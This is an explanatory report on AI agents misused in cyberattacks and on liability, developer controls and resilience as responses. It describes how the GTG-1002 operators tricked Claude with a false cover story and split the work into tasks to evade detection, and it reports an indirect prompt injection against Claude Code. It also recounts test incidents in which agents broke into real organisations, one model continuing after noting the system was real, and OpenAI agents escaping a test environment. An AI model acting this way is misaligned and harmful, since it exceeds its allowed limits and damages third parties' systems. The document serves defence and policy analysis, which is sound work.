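# Responding to the misuse of AI agents in cyberattacks: responsibility, deployment controls, model governance and resilience

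## How AI agents are misused in cyberattacks, and where an attack can be stopped

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs commands. It plans and carries out many steps towards a goal with little human direction. Businesses use agents to write software and look for weak points in their own networks, but spies and criminals also use them to break into other people's networks. Such attacks are a form of misuse, which means that a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm. People have proposed four kinds of response. Governments and courts can work out who was behind an attack and punish them or make them pay for the damage. Developers can control what their models will do and who may use them. Governments can also set rules on how developers test and release models. Finally, the organisations under attack can build systems that resist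 intruders and recover from the damage. Much of the evidence comes from AI companies, which have an interest in how the public interprets it because they sell the same models for defence that attackers misuse.

### The GTG-1002 campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, noticed suspicious activity on its service. Two months later it published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), which describes how a group used Claude Code, the company's agent for programmers, to attack roughly 30 organisations. Anthropic labelled the group GTG-1002 and judged that the Chinese state sponsored it. The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Most of the attempts failed, but Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful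 intrusions. It did not name the victims.

The attackers had put most of their own effort into scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions and connects its steps. A model by itself only produces text. Scaffolding runs it in a loop in which the model receives the goal and the results so far and picks an action, a tool carries out the action, and the output goes back to the model. GTG-1002's scaffolding took a target from a human operator, split the intrusion into small technical jobs, gave them to separate instances of Claude, and kept track of the results over several days. The tools were mostly ordinary open-source security programs. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse harmful work, so the operators posed as employees of legitimate security firms running defensive tests. Each instance received only its own job, so none had the whole plan.

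Anthropic estimated that the agent did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, based on the pace and volume of its requests. In one example, the agent spent one to four hours finding a flaw in a target's systems, preparing a way through it and gaining a foothold, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes on review. In another, the agent spent two to six hours copying and sorting a database, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes on the task. Humans chose the targets, approved the move from looking around to breaking in, authorised the use of stolen passwords, and decided which data to take. In a shorter announcement under the same title, Anthropic (2025) put this at perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign. The company corrected that announcement the day after it appeared. It had first reported that the agent made thousands of requests per second, and changed this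 to thousands of requests, often several per second.

The 80 to 90% figure is best read as a share of the work of running the intrusions after the attackers had built their framework. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that building the framework was the hardest part and took intensive human labour. Klein thought the operation would otherwise have needed a team of about ten, and described it as "not fully automatic". This is hard to reconcile with the company's own announcement, which called it a large-scale attack "executed without substantial human intervention". Klein's account, in which a few skilled people built a framework that let one operator do the work of many, fits the details better.

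The agent was also unreliable. It reported passwords that did not work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The operators therefore had to check everything it reported, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Better models could reduce this obstacle, so it is a poor basis for long-term defence.

In December 2025, Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that studies dangerous capabilities, gave Congress a fuller account, under oath, of how the company caught the group. According to the hearing record, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), an automated system flagged the activity within two weeks of the first confirmed offensive action, and human investigators then took over. Over the next ten days, they banned accounts as they found them, warned the affected organisations, worked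 with the authorities, and collected technical traces to share with partners, including other leading AI developers. Anthropic later improved its classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block or flag those that look harmful.

Congressman Seth Magaziner asked why detection had taken two weeks, a long time when an agent can get into a network in an afternoon. Graham answered that the attackers had hidden where their traffic came from, split the work into pieces that looked innocent, and deceived the model about its purpose. Anthropic also found signs that the group had passed its network access to other teams for longer operations. Banning the accounts cut off the attackers' access to Claude but could not by itself remove them from the networks they had already entered.

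### What outsiders could check

Security researchers immediately complained that Anthropic's report gave them nothing to work with. They wanted indicators of compromise, which are traces such as network addresses or file fingerprints that other organisations can use to search their own systems for the same intruder. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher quoted by CyberScoop, pointed out that the report contained none, and that the techniques in it were off-the-shelf and already detected by existing tools. A consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* rated the report as 90% showing off and 10% value. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the case but asked which tasks the AI had really accelerated compared with standard tools, how often humans had stepped in, and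 where the model had failed.

Klein replied that Anthropic had given the indicators to technology firms, research labs and others with whom it has information-sharing agreements, and did not want to release them to the general public. This partly answers Beaumont's complaint, since some defenders did get usable information. It does little to answer Easterly's, because nobody outside the company can recompute the 80 to 90% figure without prompts, logs or a list of failures. MITRE, an American non-profit, lists the campaign in its public catalogue of attacks, but it based the entry on Anthropic's own account, so the entry is not a second source. Graham's testimony was given under oath and adds some new detail, but it also comes from Anthropic.

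The evidence for attributing the campaign to China varies in strength. Klein cited overlaps in infrastructure and behaviour with known Chinese groups, and a list of targets that matched the interests of China's Ministry of State Security. The operators also kept office hours, took weekends off and stopped for a Chinese holiday, which is suggestive but easy to fake. Tiffany Saade, a researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that a Chinese state group with its own private models had little reason to use a closely watched American one, unless it wanted people to notice. Graham's simpler explanation to Congress was that the attackers chose Claude because American models were the best available. He was also arguing for limits on chip exports to China, a policy Anthropic favours, but that doesn't make his explanation wrong. The outline of the campaign seems sound, but the percentages and the degree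 of autonomy are Anthropic's own estimates.

### The stages of an intrusion

A vulnerability is a flaw in software, an exploit is a working way to abuse it, and a patch is the change that fixes it. Attackers can also get in through other means, such as stolen passwords and deceptive emails. theCUBE Research's *Verizon's 2026 DBIR and the Gap Between Risk and Response* (2026), a commentary on the telecoms company Verizon's yearly study of data breaches, reports that exploited vulnerabilities were the most common way in, appearing in 31% of the breaches Verizon analysed.

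Gaining access is only one step in an attack, and often an early one. The table lists the stages of an intrusion in order and shows who did what at each stage of the GTG-1002 campaign, according to Anthropic.

| Stage | What the intruder does | Who did it in GTG-1002 |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of target | Picks an organisation worth attacking | Humans |
| Reconnaissance | Maps the target's systems and looks for weaknesses | The agent, against several targets at once |
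| Initial access | Uses an exploit, a stolen password or a trick to get in | The agent prepared and tested the exploit; a human approved its use |
| Credential theft | Collects passwords and keys, and looks for accounts with wider powers | The agent; humans reviewed the haul and authorised its use on the most sensitive systems |
| Lateral movement | Goes from the first machine to others inside the network | The agent, after human authorisation |
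| Collection and exfiltration | Finds valuable data and copies it out | The agent sorted the data by intelligence value; a human approved what to take |
| Persistence and handover | Keeps a way back in | The agent left a hidden account and wrote up its work; the group apparently passed access to other teams |

Security professionals do nearly everything in the middle column as part of their jobs. A tester hired to probe a company's network will map it, try exploits on it and check what a stolen password gives access to. Security skills are dual use, meaning useful for both attack and defence, so it is hard to tell a good request from a bad one. Instantly flagging requests for help in finding vulnerabilities, as Magaziner suggested at the hearing, would flag hired testers as well as spies.

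Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* explains further why the campaign was hard to detect. Irregular is a security firm that tests models for Anthropic, so it is not disinterested, but its argument doesn't depend on inside knowledge. The traffic looked to Anthropic like someone securing their own systems, and to the target like a busy engineer at work. The evidence of an attack was in the sequence of requests, as the same user covered more of the target, confirmed particular weaknesses and extracted more and more organised data. A company that examines requests one at a time will miss this pattern. Irregular adds that a more careful group could spread the work over several AI providers, so that each saw only a fragment of the sequence.

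### An agent can attack with or without an attacker behind it

GTG-1002 ran its own agent for its own purposes, using its own accounts and scaffolding. This is the simplest form of misuse, and the one most proposals address.

An attacker can also hijack someone else's agent through indirect prompt injection. The attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read as it works, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Claude Code Exploited via Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) records a 2026 demonstration of this with Claude Code by researchers at 0DIN, a security group at Mozilla. A developer's agent working on a code repository that looked clean could end up running commands that gave an outsider control of the developer's machine. An identity check would not catch this, because the user is who they claim to be, and banning the account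 holder would punish the victim.

AI agents can also break into real systems when nobody intends harm. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests. The tests were hacking exercises in which a model has to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional company's network. The models were told that the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but it was connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which ran the environment. In six of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed, the models' search led them to real systems, which they entered mostly by basic means such as weak passwords. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the time of the disclosure had not noticed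 the break-ins. SecurityWeek reported in September that Anthropic had since found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in a batch of records that the first review had missed.

Days before Anthropic's disclosure, OpenAI reported that its own models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) treated the two disclosures as one story about control over AI. One important difference is that OpenAI's models had to break through a barrier to get out, while Anthropic's already had a way out.

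In both the Anthropic accidents and the espionage campaign, agents attacked real organisations after being given a false description of their situation. GTG-1002's operators lied to the model that it was taking part in a legitimate test, while the evaluators in the accidents told it in good faith, but wrongly, that it was in a simulation. In the accidents at least, some of the models had evidence that the description was false. One wrote in its reasoning that the system was real but carried on, while a newer one stopped. How well a model weighs such evidence also matters for misuse, because lying to a model is the easiest way for an attacker to misuse it.

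Different responses work for different cases, although a strong password would have helped in all of them. Punishment can deter a spy but does little to prevent an accident. Checks on users can keep out a criminal, but they don't stop a hijacked agent.

### What 832 banned accounts reveal

The broadest evidence on what most attackers do comes from *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a study by Anthropic staff of accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It covers only the 832 accounts for which they had enough detail to classify what the user had been doing. The researchers wrote a summary of each account's activity, identified the techniques in it, and matched these to MITRE ATT&CK, the catalogue of attackers' methods that most of the security industry uses. This produced 13,873 observations across 482 techniques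 and all 14 of the catalogue's broad categories.

They also gave every account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score is the sum of the threat the user poses, how much the model contributed to the harm the user asked for, and the actual or potential damage. Many risk formulas multiply their factors, but this one adds them, so an account can score high with one element missing, for instance when someone has built working malware but there is no sign of a victim. So a high score doesn't mean that an attack succeeded, or even that one took place.

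Most of the misuse was preparation for attacks. About 67% of the 832 accounts used Claude to develop malware, while only 54, or 6.5%, used it for lateral movement, which means going deeper into a victim's network. Those 54 accounts had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group, and no other technique distinguished the riskier users as well. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months of the year to 56% in the second. Use of the model to find accounts inside a compromised network rose by 8.9%, while use for phishing, or deceptive messages, fell by 8.6%. Guru and colleagues interpret this as a shift towards live operations, but acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. TechTarget reported that Verizon's study, to which Anthropic contributed much of the same data, found that attackers mostly used AI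 to automate and scale well-known techniques.

The most important finding for policy is that a user's technical skill was only weakly related to the rest of their risk score. Security teams have long judged attackers by their technical ability and range of methods. Anthropic's summary of the study, *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), reports that the least skilled users employed about 16 distinct techniques on average and the most skilled only slightly more, about 20. The correlation between technical sophistication and the rest of the risk score was 0.28, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Squaring that figure shows that about 8% of the variation in one goes along with variation in the other.

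Guru and colleagues argue that a better marker than skill is orchestration, meaning whether the user has built scaffolding that lets the agent chain the stages of an attack together by itself. They have less evidence for this than for their other findings. They argue it mainly from GTG-1002, which got the maximum score of 100 while using 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts. They could not count orchestration across all 832 accounts because the MITRE catalogue has no category for it. The argument is also partly circular, because the score rewards a large contribution from the model, and an agent that runs most of an intrusion makes a large contribution by definition. The study establishes that skill predicts little within this group, but it offers only one striking example for the reasonable hypothesis that orchestration predicts more. That hypothesis has since gained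 some support. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported in September that GTG-1002's way of working had spread to every class of actor the company investigated.

All the people in this sample got caught, and all of them were using one company's service. That limits what anyone can conclude from it:

- It gives no estimate of how common AI misuse is among attackers in general, or of how much goes undetected on Claude itself. If careful users escape notice more often than careless ones, the sample leans towards the careless.
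- It leaves out everyone who used another developer's model, or an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download and run beyond its developer's monitoring.
- An account is not a person. Graham testified that GTG-1002 worked through a network of many accounts, and someone who splits a job between providers may look harmless on each.
- There is no comparison with what the same people would have managed without AI, so the figures describe how attackers used the model and cannot measure how much it helped them.

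The rise from 33% to 56% is the figure most likely to be quoted without these caveats. It probably reflects a mix of more dangerous users, a better model and better detection.

### Where an attack can be interrupted

Before an attacker can use an AI agent in a cyberattack, someone has to train the model, someone has to release it, and the attacker has to get access to it. After the intrusion, the damage is repaired and sometimes people are held to account. Someone can intervene at each of these stages. The four responses (responsibility, deployment controls, model governance and resilience) differ mainly in which stage they apply to.

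| Point | What can happen there | Which response acts |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer teaches the model to refuse harmful requests | Deployment controls |
| Release | Testers measure what the model can do, and someone decides whether to release, restrict or withdraw it | Model governance |
| Access | The developer limits who may use the model, or gives fewer restrictions to users who prove their identity and purpose | Deployment controls, sometimes under government rules |
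| Use | Classifiers block requests, staff investigate suspicious patterns, the company bans accounts | Deployment controls |
| The target's defences | The organisation patches its software, protects its passwords, divides its network and watches for intruders | Resilience |
| Recovery | The organisation removes the intruder, restores its systems and limits the loss | Resilience |
| Accountability afterwards | Investigators establish who was behind the attack; governments and courts impose sanctions, punishment or damages | Responsibility-based response |

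Deployment controls are the measures a developer applies when offering a model. Model governance is the rules and procedures for testing, releasing, restricting or withdrawing a model, including who does the checking. Resilience is a target's ability to resist an attack, limit the damage and recover, whoever the attacker is. A responsibility-based response is an attempt to identify who must answer for an attack and impose consequences on them. It depends on attribution, which means establishing which person, group or state was behind the attack.

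GTG-1002 used a cover story and a network of accounts to get past the early points where the attack could have been stopped. Monitoring during use caught the group, but only after some of the damage. Most of the intrusions failed, which may be the most useful fact for choosing between responses, but Anthropic does not explain why. The failures would support the case for resilience if the targets' defences caused them, but would only show the limits of 2025 models if the cause was made-up passwords. On accountability, Anthropic named a state sponsor but no individuals.

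Where an attack can be stopped also depends on the kind of model. If the model stays on its developer's servers, the developer can act at every point up to and including use. The developer of an open-weight model can act during training and at release, but after that cannot control access or see what people do with the files. An attacker who switches from a hosted model to an open-weight one, an example of displacement, avoids most of the deployment controls but still faces the target's defences.

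Those defences can fail when they are installed too late, a problem that predates AI. Michael Coates, a former security chief at Twitter, testified at the same House Committee on Homeland Security hearing that many major breaches happened because organisations could not patch or otherwise protect against known flaws quickly enough. Coates expected these delays to do more harm as AI shortens the time an attack takes, above all to hospitals, schools and small businesses that have no large security team.

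## The case for holding attackers, operators and developers responsible

Supporters of this approach argue that when an intruder uses an AI agent to copy a hospital's records, the intruder and anyone whose carelessness made it easy owe the hospital and its patients compensation. They consider it unfair to leave the victims with the costs just because a machine carried out the steps. They also argue that a company that expects to pay for the damage its agents do has a reason to spend money on preventing it.

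People with very different politics support this view. Porcaro (2026), who teaches law at Duke University, argues in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* that stiff penalties would do more for safeguards than voluntary meetings, and would stop AI companies from passing their costs on to everyone else. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, has told AI companies that the government will not be their liability shield (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). In the European Parliament, the Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, for which everyone expects the manufacturer to pay. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) also reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has floated a similar idea for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

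Causing harm, deserving blame for it and being legally liable for it are different things, and when AI agents are involved, one is often present without the others. A developer helps to cause an intrusion in the sense that it would have gone differently without the developer's model. Whether the developer deserves blame depends on what it knew and what it could have done. Liability is a legal decision about who must pay or face punishment, and it doesn't always follow blame. *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026) gives the example of a tiger, whose owner in many places must pay if it hurts somebody, however careful the owner was. This rule is known as strict liability. Someone can also clearly deserve blame and never be tried, as happens with some spies. The agent has no money and no court can usefully punish it, so the argument is about the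 people and organisations behind it.

### States

The usual starting point for deciding whether a state is responsible is a set of articles that the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, finished in 2001. Courts and governments rely on many of them as statements of customary law, the unwritten rules that states accept as binding, although the articles are not a treaty. Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations.

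After investigators identify who ran an attack, lawyers ask whether that person's conduct legally counts as a state's own. Article 4 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility covers state organs, such as an army unit or an intelligence agency. If an intelligence officer runs an AI agent, the attack is the state's conduct, and it makes little difference how many of the steps the agent chose. Article 8 covers private people who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice has interpreted control strictly. In a 1986 case about American support for rebels in Nicaragua, it held that paying, training and equipping them was not enough. The test was whether the United States had effective control of the particular operations.

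Many hacking groups fail that test. According to Just Security's *The Era of AI-Orchestrated Hacking Has Begun*, China's state-affiliated groups work much like businesses, attacking widely and then selling what they steal to government and commercial customers. A group that picks its own targets and finds a government buyer afterwards probably falls outside Article 8. Anthropic's description of GTG-1002 as "state-sponsored" doesn't settle whether Article 8 applies, since a sponsor may command a group, pay it or merely tolerate it.

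Showing that a state broke international law can be just as hard. No treaty bans peacetime spying in general, and most states do it. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a study by international lawyers of how existing law applies to cyber operations, concluded that spying by computer is not unlawful in itself, although the method may be. Governments disagree about which methods are unlawful. France holds that breaking into its systems can violate its sovereignty, while Britain doubts that sovereignty is a separate rule that an intrusion can break. It is therefore unclear whether a state breaks the law by quietly copying a chemical company's files, but a state that shuts down a hospital has a much weaker case that it acted lawfully.

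Some lawyers try to avoid the problem of attribution by relying on due diligence, a state's duty to stop others from using its territory to harm another state. The duty goes back to the Corfu Channel case of 1949, in which British warships struck mines in Albanian waters. The International Court of Justice found Albania responsible without deciding who had laid the mines, because Albania must have known about them and gave no warning. For cyberattacks, the duty would require a government that knows about an attack from its territory to take reasonable steps against it. France, Germany and the Netherlands accept such a duty. Britain and Israel do not regard it as binding law in this field, and the United Nations norms of 2015 include it only as a voluntary commitment. On a broad reading, the duty could also bind the country whose data centres host the model, which would often be the United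 States.

Governments mostly rely on tools that require less legal agreement. Sanctions freeze the assets of named people or companies and forbid others to do business with them. The United States created a sanctions programme for cyberattacks in 2015, and the European Union followed in 2019. Indictments formally charge named individuals with crimes and put the prosecutors' account on the public record. In March 2025 the US Justice Department announced charges against employees of i-Soon, a Chinese contractor, and two officers of China's Ministry of Public Security. Prosecutors alleged that i-Soon hacked partly on the orders of Chinese agencies and partly on its own initiative. That mixture makes it harder to attribute the hacking to China under Article 8, but it doesn't prevent prosecutors from charging the individuals.

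None of these tools compensates the victim. Individuals can rarely sue a foreign state, because courts grant states immunity. In 2017 a US appeals court refused to let a man in Maryland sue Ethiopia for allegedly infecting his computer with spyware, because part of the wrong had happened abroad.

### Criminals, and intent when the agent chose the steps

Computer-crime law covers ordinary criminals fairly well, even those who leave the work to an agent. Under Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, prosecutors must show that defendants made a computer do something with the intent to gain access they knew was unauthorised. The defendants need not have had a particular computer or data in mind. Someone who tells an agent to break into any badly protected clinic therefore has the necessary intent, even if the agent picks the clinic. California's computer-crime law likewise covers anyone who knowingly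 causes someone else's system "to be accessed".

Intent is harder to prove when the user's instructions are vaguer. A user who tells an agent to earn money online, and later learns that it broke into a shop's accounts to do so, may have been foolish without intending a break-in. Prosecutors would look for signs that the user knew, such as having approved the agent's actions. GTG-1002's operators approved the break-ins, so they would struggle to deny intent. Agents that need fewer approvals will leave less evidence of this kind.

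OpenAI is now the test case for whether a company is responsible for what its AI agents do. After its agents broke into Hugging Face during a security test in July 2026, Fortune (2026) noted that hacking is a felony when a human does it, but that the law is unclear on whether OpenAI's agents are an extension of the company. In September, the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in San Francisco, arguing that it "is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*).

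The group relies on California's computer-crime law, which requires the defendant to have acted knowingly. It alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control and lacked proper safeguards, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit", and its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* maintains that nobody instructed the agents to target Hugging Face. Companies will be much more exposed to liability if the court accepts general knowledge that agents are out of control than if it requires knowledge of the particular break-in.

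Since January 2026, section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that the plaintiffs cite the section to rule out this defence. A defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability or argue that someone else was at fault, and in a misuse case there is always someone else to blame.

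### Companies that run or build agents

Most claims against a company for harm it did not intend rest on negligence. The victim must show that the company owed them a duty of care, breached it by taking less care than a reasonable company would, and so caused damage of a kind it could have foreseen.

An AI developer can contest each element of a negligence claim. It is easy to establish that a developer owes a duty to its customers, but harder to establish a duty to a stranger whom a customer attacks, and American courts are generally reluctant to require one party to control another's conduct. To decide whether the developer breached a duty, judges and juries would have to determine which safeguards are reasonable in a field that changes every few months. To prove causation, the victim must show that the attack would probably have failed if the developer had been careful. The developer can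 respond that the criminal would have used another model, an argument that gets stronger as good open-weight models spread.

A criminal's decision to attack, which lawyers call an intervening act, can also break the causal link between a company's carelessness and the damage. American law makes an important exception when the risk of that crime is what made the conduct careless. A caretaker who leaves master keys in the lobby, for example, can't escape liability by blaming the burglar. A developer that sells a capable hacking agent with weak checks seems to be in a similar position, and its case gets weaker the more closely its own warnings match what happened. Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts makes it harder for the company to call the next misuse unforeseeable, so a badly designed liability rule could lead developers to investigate or publish less.

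Plaintiffs are already trying to hold developers liable despite the intervening act, in cases unrelated to hacking. In *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026), an anonymous plaintiff accuses OpenAI of negligent entrustment, a claim typically made against someone who lends a car to a driver they know is drunk. Top Class Actions (2026) reported that Florida's attorney general had opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI's alleged role in a deadly university shooting. Negligent entrustment could apply to a cyberattack if the developer's monitoring had already flagged the user and nobody acted.

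The suits over Hugging Face avoid this difficulty because OpenAI's agents carried out the break-in without a criminal directing them. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company in November 2026 for creating a public nuisance and misleading the public about its testing. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment they could escape. Stanciuc's *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (2026) reports that Bonta cites OpenAI's admission that it lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing. The state is seeking a court order, the surrender of profits and $2,500 per violation. OpenAI objects that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major laboratory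 has. Even a complete victory for Bonta would do little to settle whether a developer is liable when its customer is the attacker.

Victims can also sue under product liability law, where they need not prove carelessness, only that a product was defective and that the defect harmed them. American courts, however, often judge a design by asking whether a safer one was practical. The first dispute is whether an AI model is a product or a service. *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) discusses the case that made this question prominent, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which concerned a chatbot and the suicide of a 14-year-old. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product claims to proceed to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. That distinction may help victims of cyberattacks, because their complaints concern what an agent did to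 their systems and have little to do with speech.

Porcaro would go further and apply strict liability to advanced AI, treating it like blasting with dynamite. Whoever engages in such a dangerous activity pays for the harm it causes, regardless of precautions. The company that hosts a model and the person who uses it could then each be liable for the whole loss. Porcaro concedes that courts have traditionally applied this doctrine to physical injury and property damage, while most cyberattacks cause financial loss or expose data. Kahn lists other drawbacks, including that strict liability could curtail open-source AI and might not work at all.

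### Where the law stood in early December 2026

The European Union has gone furthest in writing rules on liability. Its revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that develops an agent or sells it under its own brand counts as the manufacturer. The company is liable for physical injury, psychological harm and the destruction of non-professional data even if it was not at fault, and no contract term can remove the victim's right to compensation. The directive does not cover purely financial losses.

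Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that courts can help victims prove their case by ordering companies to disclose documents in an understandable form, and by presuming a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Manufacturers can defend themselves by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time, though Finland excludes this defence. Under the directive, a third party's contribution to the harm does not reduce the manufacturer's liability if a defect was also a cause.

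Member states had to put these rules into national law by 9 December 2026, for products placed on the market after 8 December. With less than four months to go, Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps and five had made no visible progress. Older products stay under the old rules, but Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) points out that a substantial update can bring one under the new directive. This could matter a good deal because developers update their models so often.

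In 2022, the European Commission made a companion proposal that would have made it easier to sue over AI in cases outside product liability, but withdrew it in 2025. In an October 2026 debate, the Maltese socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake", and the Swedish centre-right member Arba Kokalari answered that the EU's AI Act was already a full rulebook. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI governance, told Jahangir (2026) in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that several members see a gap where companies' experiments harm European businesses.

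In the United States, liability still depends mainly on state law and on judges. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties want the makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability when someone misuses the models. The AI LEAD Act, an earlier bill that Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products under federal law. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question.

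### An invented case: a hospital loses its patients' records

Suppose a criminal pays a monthly fee for an agent advertised as a tool for testing network security. The small company that runs the service, the operator, wrote the scaffolding and buys access to a model from a large developer. The criminal enters the name of a hospital in California and asks for anything that can be sold. The agent finds a login system that the hospital has left unpatched for five weeks, gets in and copies the records of 200,000 patients. It then deletes part of the appointments database to hide its traces. The hospital cancels operations for two days, and one patient becomes seriously ill because of the delay. The criminal lives in a country that does not extradite its citizens.

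| Who | What they might have to answer for | Where the claim could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The criminal | Criminal charges for the break-in, the theft and the deletion; damages | Nobody can identify or arrest them, or they have no money |
| The criminal's home country | Directing the attack (Article 8), or knowingly tolerating it (due diligence) | No sign of direction; many states dispute the duty; only the US government can bring the claim |
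| The operator | Negligence, negligent entrustment, a defective product | It had no reason to suspect this customer; it owed strangers no duty; it goes bankrupt |
| The developer | Negligence, a defective product | The operator and the criminal both stand in between; its safeguards were reasonable; another model would have done the job |
| The hospital | Failing to protect its patients' data | Five weeks was a reasonable delay; patients cannot show the harm the law requires |

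The criminal is plainly to blame, and the agent's choices help the defence only a little. Because the criminal asked for theft, not deletion, prosecutors might have to argue that the damage was reckless rather than intentional, which is a lesser offence under US federal law.

The other claims depend heavily on the kind of damage. The patient who became ill has the strongest case, since every doctrine covers physical injury. The hospital's lost income is harder to recover because courts often refuse compensation in negligence for purely financial loss, as California's Supreme Court did in 2019 in a suit by businesses over a gas leak near Los Angeles. Patients whose records the agent copied but who have lost no money have a case of middling strength, because American courts disagree about when exposure alone counts as harm.

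Those patients may find it easiest to sue the hospital. California law lets patients claim $1,000 each, without proving loss, if a provider negligently releases their medical information. For 200,000 patients, that comes to $200 million. A state appeals court has limited such claims to cases in which someone viewed the records, but if a criminal sells them, the buyers will probably view them. Regulators also pursue breached organisations. The Miami Herald's *California attorney general sues 23andMe for data breach* reports that Bonta accused the genetic testing company of failing to protect its customers' data in a 2023 attack that affected nearly seven million people. Liability can therefore fall on whoever is easiest to pursue, even if they are also a victim of the attack.

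If the hospital were in Germany and the agent were new enough for the revised directive to apply, the injured patient could sue the operator as the manufacturer without having to prove that it was careless. A court would still have to decide whether being too easy to misuse made the agent defective, even though it did what its user wanted. The hospital could not use the directive, because only individuals can claim and the hospital uses its data for professional purposes. Patients whose only complaint was that someone had copied their records could not use it either.

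### Is agency too spread out?

Critics of this approach doubt that anyone can be fairly singled out for blame in cases like the hospital's. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines open a "responsibility gap", because their makers can't predict what they will do and so don't deserve the blame for it. Tang and Saadé make a more practical version of the argument in *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem* (2026), which Microsoft funded. They name five parties who might have to answer for an agent: its developer, the platform that hosts it, the organisation that deploys it, the person it acts for, and an adversary who manipulates it. Intent reaches the final action only through settings, permissions, memory and learned behaviour, all of which can change along the way. They conclude that existing law offers only partial guidance.

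For deliberate misuse, the responsibility gap looks smaller than Matthias's argument suggests. The criminal in the hospital case wanted the theft, and courts routinely divide a loss among several careless defendants. The victims lack a culprit they can reach, a clear duty on the companies in between, and a law that counts stolen data as damage. Legislators could fix the last two without settling any philosophical question about agency. The argument that agency is spread out is much stronger for accidents and hijacked agents, where perhaps no one wanted the result or even knew about it.

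Some experts Tang and Saadé consulted would assign responsibility in advance, through contracts and technical limits, so that companies can price the risk and insure against it. If deployers bear all the responsibility, they will adopt agents slowly, and if platforms bear it, they may restrict what agents can do. Contracts can settle how the operator and the developer share a loss, but the hospital never signed one, so it still needs a law that gives it a claim.

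## The case for safeguards and monitoring by the model's developer

The company that hosts a model can act while an attack is still going on. An attacker's agent sends the company a new request each time it needs the model to choose its next step. The company can refuse to answer, pass the request to a weaker model or close the account, all without knowing who the attacker is. Anthropic was able to ban GTG-1002's accounts based on their activity, without a court order or proof of who sponsored the group. A block takes effect at once, whereas extraditing the criminal in the hospital case could take years, if it were possible at all.

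A developer's safeguards also protect more people than a victim's do. A hospital that patches its login system protects only itself, but a developer that improves a classifier protects everyone the model's users might attack. The developer can also compare attacks on many victims, which is how Anthropic could study 832 banned accounts. Developers lose these advantages with open-weight models, and having them requires a private company to inspect what its customers write.

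### One request and the checks it meets

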